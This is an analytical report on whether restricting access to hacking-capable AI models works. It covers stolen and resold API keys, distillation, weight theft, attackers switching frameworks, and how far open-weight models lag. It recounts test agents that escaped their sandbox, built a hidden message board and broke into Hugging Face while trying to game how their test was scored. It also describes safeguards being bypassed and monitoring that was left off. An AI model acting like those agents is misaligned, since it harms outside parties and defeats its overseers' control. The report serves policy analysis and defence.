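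An agent using Artex can steal data within minutes, so removing a server within a week is too late to help the victim, and an analyst who reads the alarm an hour later may be too late as well. To respond in time, the company would have to let software cut off a suspicious machine or account automatically. That is easy to accept for an accountant's laptop but much harder for a hospital's patient records, where a false alarm could interrupt treatment.

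## Does a hosted AI agent leak the way a downloaded program does?

The developer of a hosted model can shut off an attacker's agent, because the agent needs an answer from the developer's computers before each step. The vendor of a cracked framework can't do this. Neither can a hospital under attack, although it can disconnect a suspicious machine on its own network. Access to hosted models still leaks, and criminals were already reselling it in 2024.

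### Where the check runs

A downloaded framework contains everything needed to run an attack, so anyone who removes its licence check has a complete working copy. Only one person needs the skill to do this, since everybody else can copy the result.

A hosted model runs on the developer's servers, which check the key sent with each request before passing the request to the model. Users can rewrite any software on their own computers, including the harness, but that only changes what they send. If the server rejects the key, they get no answer, and they can't produce one locally because they don't have a copy of the model.

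However, the server checks the key and not who is using it, so a stolen key works until somebody revokes it. Similarly, a criminal can't delete the filters on a hosted model, but may find a wording that gets a request past them.

| | Licensed framework | Hosted agent | Open-weight agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user holds | The whole program | An account or key, and often a harness | The model's weights and a harness |
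| Can the vendor revoke access? | It can withhold updates and let the licence expire, but a cracked copy keeps working | Yes, by closing the account or revoking the key | No |
| What the vendor sees | Sales, downloads and updates | Requests and answers, with exemptions for some customers | Nothing after the download |
| Do old versions keep working? | Yes, once cracked | Only while the developer runs them | Yes |
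| What a thief must take | One copy | A key, and another after each ban; the weights for a permanent copy | Nothing, because anyone can download it |

In one respect, a stolen account is worse for defenders than a stolen program. A cracked framework falls behind the current release, which allowed Google to write signatures that match the old versions but not the new one. An account gives access to whatever the developer currently offers its owner, so a thief may get a better model on the day of its release.

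### Stolen and resold accounts

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which rents out OpenAI's models, was a form of vetted access. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), filed in a federal court in Virginia, describes it as a limited service with eligibility criteria. Only customers with further approval could fully control its content filters. The service also monitored use for signs of abuse.

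Criminals got around the eligibility checks by using keys stolen from customers who had already passed them. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered the abuse in late July 2024 and found that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites. Microsoft revoked the first stolen key but soon saw more on an anonymous message board.

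Microsoft calls the group behind this Storm-2139. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides its members into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them at different prices; and users, who made thousands of abusive images, many of them sexual images of celebrities. The case is good evidence of how access to a hosted model leaks, but not of how useful that access is for hacking.

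In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten people it could not yet name, and the court allowed it to seize a website the group depended on. Members then began blaming one another, and some apparently emailed tips to Microsoft's lawyers. One sender claimed that a single proxy, which relayed customers' requests, had more than 3,500 users, but the sender may have been a member trying to shift the blame. By February 2025 Microsoft had named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

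It took seven months from the first stolen key to identify those people. Revoking an Azure key takes far less time, and it cuts off a user in Iran as completely as one in Illinois. Microsoft's court order against Cobalt Strike servers had much less effect outside the United States. The lawsuit was still useful because revoking keys one at a time didn't stop people from finding new ones. Microsoft says the seizure disrupted the group but doesn't say how many stolen keys were in use before and after.

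The trade has since grown and now serves hackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys. The activist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and other organisations, broke into at least 14, and took about 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions. The activist's software switched between keys, which mixed the malicious requests with those of the keys' real owners.

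Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money to keep it private, found keys to AI services while breaking into companies. They used one of these keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The company whose key was stolen paid for the computing, and the requests appeared under its name.

Brokers sell stolen keys to unofficial resellers, who replace the keys as they stop working. Buyers also get cheated. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold customers what it called cheap access to Claude but connected them to a different model, then stole and sold their Anthropic logins.

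How long each theft lasts matters a great deal. Suppose that a developer has 10,000 customers and that each has a 1% chance per year of losing control of a key, which gives 100 thefts a year. The number of stolen keys in use on an average day is:

thefts per year × days each key keeps working ÷ 365

If a stolen key works for three weeks, as the ShinyHunters one did, about six stolen keys are in use on an average day. If the developer notices within a day, that average falls to about 0.3. A cracked program doesn't stop working, so the leaks accumulate, and after five years 500 could still be in use.

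Anthropic now requires some vetted customers to use keys that expire within seven days. That limit would have cut the three weeks to one at most. It is less effective if the thief still has access to the customer's machine when the replacement key arrives. Anthropic describes malicious software that kept collecting a victim's new logins after the old ones had been reset.

Attackers can also get in through suppliers, as the group that reached Mythos Preview did. A Russian-speaking criminal whom Anthropic calls GTG-50020 broke into an AI vendor's system for evaluating models and took keys for several developers' products. The criminal then targeted about thirty AI companies in roughly four days, seeking access to an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says that more than a dozen different attempts all failed.

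The attackers in these cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models. That is encouraging for a programme that limits the strongest models to vetted customers and puts heavy safeguards on the public version, though Anthropic could count only the misuse it detected.

### False purposes

Some attackers open their own accounts and lie about what they are doing. The best-known case is a campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack* reports that the group posed as a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. It targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Claude did 80 to 90% of the work without human help.

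The campaign succeeded against some of its targets. Piscitello, in *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign*, quotes Anthropic's description of it as the first documented case of an AI agent getting into confirmed high-value targets to collect intelligence. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them. This timeline does not show how long the group had been active before it was detected.

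Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) was its second major disclosure in three months. In August it had described GTG-2002, a criminal who used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. GTG-2002 apparently worked without a team, yet stole data from more than half as many organisations as the state-sponsored group in the later report targeted.

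Anthropic banned the accounts in both cases. After GTG-1002 it also notified the victims, shared its findings with governments and other companies, and added new filters, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. The bans stopped the attackers from using those accounts but couldn't recover data already taken from the victims' networks. They also did little to contain GTG-1002's method. By September 2026 Anthropic had seen it in every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals.

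Attackers also keep whatever the model made for them before the ban. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search security products and network equipment for flaws around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in a month. The group stored the working exploits in a private collection, which it still had after its accounts were banned.

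Vetting protects better against users who lie about their purpose than against stolen keys. GTG-1002 only had to pose as a security firm when prompting the model. To get into Anthropic's Red Team tier, it would also have had to convince a reviewer by showing accreditation, certified testers or a recent client report. A state agency could probably build or buy a company that met those requirements, as criminals reportedly did when they set up sham companies to get Brute Ratel, but that would take money and time and give the developer a company to investigate afterwards.

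### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without an account and without the filters on the developer's servers. A stolen model is therefore very similar to a cracked framework. It needs much more expensive hardware, but a well-funded gang could rent that.

The best-known leak of a model's weights is that of Meta's LLaMA language model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights to researchers whose applications it approved, and about a week later somebody shared them on the forum 4chan, making them available to anybody. Meta had given out the weights deliberately, so the leak resembles the one at Shellter, where a customer lost or misused its copy. It is weaker evidence about models like Mythos or GPT-6 Cyber, because customers don't receive their weights and a thief would have to take them from the developer or a cloud provider.

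The size of a model's weights offers some protection against theft. A trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte. The ShinyHunters affiliates took more than that from one technology provider, but a developer can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. Copying a terabyte takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second and more than 11 days at 1 megabyte a second. The slower limit gives the developer a much better chance of noticing. The limit would have to cover all those computers together, or a thief could copy a different part of the model from each.

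Such limits matter because an intruder can get deep inside a developer's network. In July 2026, OpenAI's own test agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters, a group of linked computers. An outside attacker with that access would probably be much closer to the weights than one with a customer's key. OpenAI has since tightened access to its models' weights.

### Training a rival on the answers

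Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, lets a company copy some of a model's ability without taking the weights. Developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic objects to rivals that do it secretly, through false accounts and stolen keys.

Anthropic attributes the largest such campaign it has measured to Alibaba, the Chinese company that makes the Qwen models. It counted more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. At its peak the campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of at most about 860 a day per account, which a busy coding agent might also make, so no single account had to look very unusual. Anthropic competes with Alibaba and has an interest in how governments see this practice, but it also has account records that outsiders do not have.

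The bans had little effect at first. Alibaba had split its access between two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic closed the first pool of nearly 5,000, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Even a lasting ban can't remove what a rival's model has already learned.

Another Chinese company, Zhipu, tried to extract hacking skills in particular before it released GLM 5.3. It first used Anthropic's Fable, but Fable's cyber safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American developer's leading model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

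Blocking hacking requests may not be enough to keep hacking skills from leaking this way. Anthropic says its own experiments found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities, including in hacking, even when the copied answers contain little on the subject, because the copy picks up general reasoning. The copy does not inherit the original model's safeguards. If Anthropic is right, filters on hacking requests slow down a rival like Zhipu but can miss one that asks about ordinary programming.

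Restricting the number of users probably works better. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use. To match Alibaba's total over the same three months, an organisation with 75 approved users would need about 22,000 exchanges a day from each, which Anthropic would probably notice.

Distillation is also far harder than cracking a licence check. The company doing it needs its own model, a lot of computing power and staff who know how to train models, and the copy may still be worse than the original. A ransomware gang is unlikely to attempt this. But if the company publishes the new model's weights, the gang can download them and run the model on its own computers like any other program.

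### An authorised agent that exceeds its orders

An AI agent chooses many of its own steps, so it can attack the wrong target even when its user is honest. The leaked frameworks never posed this risk because they only carried out commands.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

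Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents that were stuck rarely gave up. They turned an internal service for installing software into a message board, used it to reach the internet, and began looking for ways to cheat.

METR, which evaluates AI models, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined anyway, while others refused.

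The agents gained access to dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and accessed a limited amount of private data. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI (2026) found that they had used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on other services.

OpenAI first said that the agents attacked another company to get the answers to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many already had the hidden code for their task but believed the scoring program would reject it if they had cheated to get it. OpenAI's scoring program made no such check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

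METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and missed a small part of the activity, so their counts are approximate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information before publication, although METR says the text notes any removal that was important to its conclusions. Still, OpenAI's separate report gives the same account of the main events.

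Customer vetting would not have prevented the break-in. The user was OpenAI, a real company with skilled staff, testing its own models on its own computers for a legitimate reason. It would have passed every check in its own Daybreak programme. The harm came from how the agents pursued a goal that OpenAI had approved.

The same thing could happen to a bank's red team. If the team's agent makes no progress on the systems named in the contract, it may instead try a password it finds for one of the bank's suppliers, which never agreed to a test. WorkOS was in much the same position when it lost customer data to a researcher's escaped Artex agent, so the risk exists whether a model is hosted or published. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

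Vetted access may even make such accidents more likely, because approved customers get models that refuse less. But the July test was an extreme case. OpenAI later found that its agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems during ExploitGym when it used the instructions and harness from the public version of ChatGPT. Still, at the 0.07% rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-6 Cyber without safety instructions, 10,000 assignments would produce about seven violations.

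The developer of a hosted model can read an agent's reasoning and stop every copy at once, so it is well placed to catch an agent that strays. After the break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage, which nobody could do to the copies of Artex. But these powers help only if the developer uses them in time. OpenAI had software that monitors its models' reasoning, but it was not running any such monitor on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

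People had also missed earlier warnings. An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and the staff on call let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own systems, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came three days later.

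## Do criminals switch when one tool is closed to them?

Banning an account or seizing a control server prevents an attack only if the attacker has no good alternative. Zhipu had one when Fable's safeguards hindered it, and criminals have been switching frameworks in much the same way since about 2020. Their record gives some idea of how often a control stops attacks and how often attackers just change tools.

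### The move away from Cobalt Strike

By August 2022, state-backed groups and ransomware gangs were using the free framework Sliver alongside Cobalt Strike or instead of it, according to Microsoft's *Looking for the Sliver lining* (2022). SC Media's *Sliver C2 framework adoption on the rise* names the ransomware affiliate FIN12 as one of Sliver's heaviest users. HKCERT's *Hackers adopt Sliver toolkit as a Cobalt Strike alternative* reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks had seen other attackers switch to Brute Ratel.

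Early figures suggest that many gangs kept using Cobalt Strike, and a gang that keeps it while adding Sliver has not really switched. Recorded Future (2022) detected more than 17,000 control servers of all kinds in 2022, 30% more than in 2021, and Cobalt Strike was still among the most common. By the first half of 2026, Sliver had passed Cobalt Strike in Spamhaus' ranking.

No single program replaced Cobalt Strike's Beacon as its share of Mandiant's investigations fell. Criminals seem to have spread across many tools. Mandiant's figures are shares of the cases it investigated, so they can't show whether the number of attacks fell.

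The evidence on newer open-source frameworks is thin. infosecstuff's *C2 Frameworks That Dominate the Underground* (2025), a post on a small security blog, lists Havoc among the five most influential frameworks, with Cobalt Strike, Sliver, Brute Ratel and Mythic, but leaves out AdaptixC2, another open-source framework. A blogger's ranking is much weaker evidence than a count of servers or victims, so it is hard to say how many attackers moved to Havoc or AdaptixC2.

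### Detection, takedowns and preference

Microsoft and HKCERT both say attackers moved away from Cobalt Strike because defenders got better at stopping it. The timing supports this explanation, because attackers were already using Sliver and Brute Ratel before the court order of March 2023. Takedowns therefore cannot have started the move, though they may have sped it up.

Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, switched to Sliver after defenders learned to recognise two of its own malware programs, WellMess and WellMail. PCrisk's *Sliver and Brute Ratel Replace Cobalt Strike* quotes an official advisory on the switch, which was probably meant to keep the SVR's access to some existing victims. The SVR often set up separate control servers for each victim, so finding one would not have revealed the rest. The exposure of its malware made extra work for the SVR, but Sliver was available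 for free.

Some attackers would choose open-source tools even if commercial ones were unrestricted. The DFIR Report's *Lets Open(Dir) Some Presents* describes an attacker who used only open-source software, with free scanners to find vulnerable websites and then Metasploit and Sliver to control the machines behind them. That attacker may never have used a commercial framework, in which case controls on Cobalt Strike could not have affected their choice of tools.

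Comparing where servers are hosted and which organisations are attacked would help separate these causes. If takedowns drove gangs away, Cobalt Strike should have declined most at American hosting companies, which must obey American courts. Bridewell found that 42% of the servers it tracked in 2025 were in China, which fits this explanation, although China's share may have been just as high before 2023. If detection was the main cause, use should have fallen fastest against organisations with good security. Mandiant's clients probably have better security than most, and its figures fell more steeply than the server counts.

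### What counts as harm prevented

A control can prevent harm without driving anyone out of crime. Suppose a gang breaks into four companies a month until it loses its framework. It spends two weeks learning another, which prevents two break-ins, and then succeeds a quarter less often for two months, which prevents two more. The control has prevented four of the 48 break-ins the gang would have carried out that year, or about 8%. It would prevent almost nothing if the gang could learn the new tool in a day, and might prevent all the remaining attacks if nobody in the gang could use the new tool.

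Higher costs work in a similar way, since few beginners could pay what Conti paid for Cobalt Strike.

Controls may therefore do most to reduce the number of capable attackers. Riegler and colleagues accept that without a leading model, the typical attacker lacks the expertise to build a good harness. They call this largely irrelevant because policy targets states and organised gangs, which have that expertise. But typical attackers still matter because there are many more of them.

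The number of people who can find flaws is growing. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that look for software flaws, found that public records from January to October 2026 credited 2.6 times as many finders as a year earlier. First-time finders received 70% of the credits. The same tools have presumably increased the number of capable attackers, but there is no public count of them.

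The delay a control imposes on an attacker is also hard to measure. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight releases, distinguishes the time before an equally capable open model appears from the time a skilled attacker needs to get an adequate substitute by any route. A gang with a stolen account may not have to wait for the open model, while another gang may lack the hardware to run that model once it appears. The paper also counts the time honest defenders lose, because a control that delays them longer than it delays criminals could do more harm than good.

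### Villager and CyberStrikeAI

Villager is a free AI harness from a Chinese group called Cyberspike. It connects DeepSeek's models to Kali Linux, a standard collection of hacking programs. Regalado and Rousseau (2025) counted 10,030 downloads of Villager between its release on 23 July 2025 and their report on 11 September. In that report, *Cyberspike Villager*, they warn that criminals may adopt the tool as they did Cobalt Strike.

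The download count doesn't measure attacks, because it can include a student who installs the package three times, security companies that examine new software, and automated systems that copy the whole library. The total averages about 200 downloads a day, but Regalado and Rousseau saw only a little over 200 every three days during their investigation. Most of the downloads must have come at other times, perhaps in bursts when automated systems collected a new version.

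Regalado and Rousseau do not name any victims. They treat Villager's presence on VirusTotal as confirmation that attackers are using such tools, but anyone, including a defender, can upload a file there. Cyberspike's 2023 product is a better reason for suspicion, because it contained AsyncRAT, a remote-control program popular with criminals, and could record keystrokes and take over webcams. Villager deletes its working environments and their logs after 24 hours, so the lack of known victims is only weak evidence that nobody has misused it.

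CyberStrikeAI, an open-source harness that works with more than 100 security tools, appeared on GitHub in November 2025. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* found it running at 21 internet addresses between 20 January and 26 February 2026, 16 of them in China, Singapore or Hong Kong. Running servers are better evidence of use than downloads, but one person can rent several, and some may belong to honest testers.

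Team Cymru also believes that CyberStrikeAI's developer has ties to the Chinese government. The developer's GitHub profile listed an award from a national vulnerability database overseen by the Ministry of State Security, but the listing was later removed. The award is some evidence that the developer had contact with the state, but not that the state uses the tool. Team Cymru connected one of the 21 addresses to a known criminal campaign.

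### The FortiGate campaign

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon's investigators learned much about the campaign from plans, victims' details and source code that the attacker had left on a publicly accessible server. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes the attacker as one person or a small group, probably after money, with low to medium technical skill.

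The attacker looked for firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet, then tried commonly reused passwords. This worked where the password was weak and no second proof of identity was required, so the attacker didn't need a software flaw. The firewalls' settings files contained more passwords and a map of the network behind each device. The attacker sorted this information with AI-written scripts and used it to enter the victims' internal networks.

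In several organisations, the attacker took the complete database of account credentials. The attacker also targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before encrypting a victim's files. Amazon does not report that any ransomware followed.

The attacker used at least two commercial AI services, one to write tools and plan attacks and another for advice on moving through a particular network. In one case the attacker gave a service the full layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to reach more machines. The resulting collection of tools looked like the work of a well-staffed development team.

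The attacker still struggled whenever a network differed from the AI's plan. Most attacks beyond the simplest automated ones failed because the victim had installed a patch or closed the relevant route. The attacker could not fix the failed exploits and moved on to easier targets, so good defences protected the organisations that had them but did not stop the campaign.

A ban by one AI provider might have had a similarly limited effect, since the attacker already used another. Amazon does not say whether either provider closed an account, so the case does not show how quickly the attacker would have switched after a ban.

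Team Cymru linked CyberStrikeAI to the campaign; Amazon does not name the tool. Team Cymru found the harness running at one of the two addresses Amazon had published and saw traffic from that address to FortiGate devices. This is strong evidence that the attacker's server ran CyberStrikeAI, but weaker evidence that CyberStrikeAI carried out the break-ins, because traffic records identify the machines that communicated, not the program responsible. Team Cymru last saw the harness there on 30 January, 19 days before the campaign ended, and Amazon found that the attacker had many other tools.

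### How far open-weight models trail

Restricting access to a hosted model loses much of its value once criminals can download an equally capable one. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured how long open models take to match leading closed ones. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, matched Anthropic's February model, Opus 4.6, on short hacking tasks. On longer attacks through simulated networks, it matched only Opus 4.5 from the previous November. The delay was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

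Other measurements give somewhat different answers. Lee and Barry (2026) tested the newer GLM-5.3 for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Lbath and colleagues compared open and closed models on twelve security benchmarks, and also dated when each kind first did the work on real software without human help. Researchers at Lyptus measured the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

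| Source | Measurement | Delay for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Combined index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus | Length of hacking tasks | About 5.7 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |
| Lbath and colleagues | Finding and confirming flaws in real software, with most results correct | About 10 months |
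| Lbath and colleagues | The same work, with an expert's accuracy | About 14 months |

The delays on real software are upper limits, because somebody has to use a new model and publish the result before the researchers can count it. Benchmarks avoid that wait but leave out some of the difficulties of a real attack. Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate for the model's ability alone.

Switching to an open model may save an attacker money. The AI Security Institute estimated that a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use advertised prices, and DeepSeek's model got less far through the network. Closing one model to criminals cannot raise their costs for long if an adequate substitute is cheaper.

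### Anthropic's forecast

Anthropic predicted in June that many rivals would match Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but OpenAI had already nearly caught up. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), published in May, reports that GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step network attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview at the time.

The more worrying part of the forecast was that a company might release such a model without adequate safeguards. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was premature in arguing, at the end of June, that open models had already made the dispute over restricted access pointless. In July, the AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before the planned release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it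 could not build a complete exploit for any of 41 browser flaws, while the best models did so for about 20. Kimi K3 did complete the 32-step attack once in ten attempts.

GLM-5.3 came much closer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Zhipu announced a two-week delay in publishing the weights so it could test and strengthen the model's safeguards. The weights would then come out at the end of August, less than five months after Mythos Preview and less than three months after Anthropic's forecast.

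Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". On a test of browser exploits, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview, a difference that could easily be chance. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated attacks. Anthropic has an interest in these findings because it competes with Zhipu, GLM-5.3's developer, and favours restricted access, but CAISI also placed GLM-5.3 only about four months behind the leading American models.

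The forecast therefore came true early for at least one open model, but its prediction that "many" companies would release models without safeguards has not yet come true. The leading developers have also advanced since then, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers on 5 November. If open models keep pace, with a delay of four to eight months, an open equivalent would appear between March and July 2027. The AI Security Institute warns, however, that it cannot predict from its measurements whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps in ability.

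### Whether defenders can repair flaws in time

Mythos Preview's lead over GLM-5.3 lasted about 140 days, and many software companies need most of that time to fix a flaw. Lbath and colleagues examined 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Chrome fixed flaws credited to AI systems much faster, in a median of 16 to 26 days.

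Users then have to install the fix. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, half of the vulnerable machines had the patch after 27 days when updates were silent and automatic, and after 41 days when people installed them by hand. Together, these figures give a rough idea of what a 140-day lead can achieve for a flaw reported on its first day.

| Software | Time to produce a fix | Time for half the machines to install it | Total |
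|---|---|---|---|
| Typical vendor, manual updates | 110 days | 41 days | 151 days |
| Typical vendor, automatic updates | 110 days | 27 days | 137 days |
| Vendor as quick as Chrome, automatic updates | 21 days | 27 days | 48 days |

With a typical vendor and manual updates, more than half the machines are still vulnerable when the lead ends. Automatic updates leave only three days to spare, and only for flaws that somebody reports at the start. The figures come from different products and periods, so the totals are approximate, but they suggest a quick vendor can benefit far more from early access.

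Mozilla may be the best example. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that, after gaining access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months. It could fix its own code without waiting for an outside maintainer to read a report.

Flaws found in other people's software are fixed less often. Lbath and colleagues found that maintainers had fixed 25% of the Anthropic reports that a security firm had reviewed, but only 5% of those sent to them directly. In total, maintainers had fixed 629 of 5,087 reports, whereas Garrity counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger. The counts may differ because they treat duplicates and completed fixes differently, but by either count most of the reported flaws remain open. Smaller programmes that chose their reports carefully had 58 to 94%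 of them fixed.

A published fix can also show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, from which it built eight working exploits without help. In October, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could also turn fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Once an open model can do this, users who delay an update face a greater risk.

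So far, public records do not show attackers moving faster. CISA, the American cyber defence agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. Lbath and colleagues found that, for flaws added within 90 days of their public record, the median delay stayed between two and five days from 2022 to 2026. Mandiant's figures show attacks coming sooner, but much of that change came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. The 2026 catalogue figures cover only flaws published by mid-July, about six weeks before GLM-5.3's weights came out, so they cannot show what criminals have done with it.

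There have been some signs of change since then. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed during what people called "Black October", and suggests that the cyber risks of AI were beginning to appear. These were disclosures rather than attacks, and defenders found some of the flaws first. But in one case from that month, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a language that runs many websites, within six weeks of one another, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed disclosure date.
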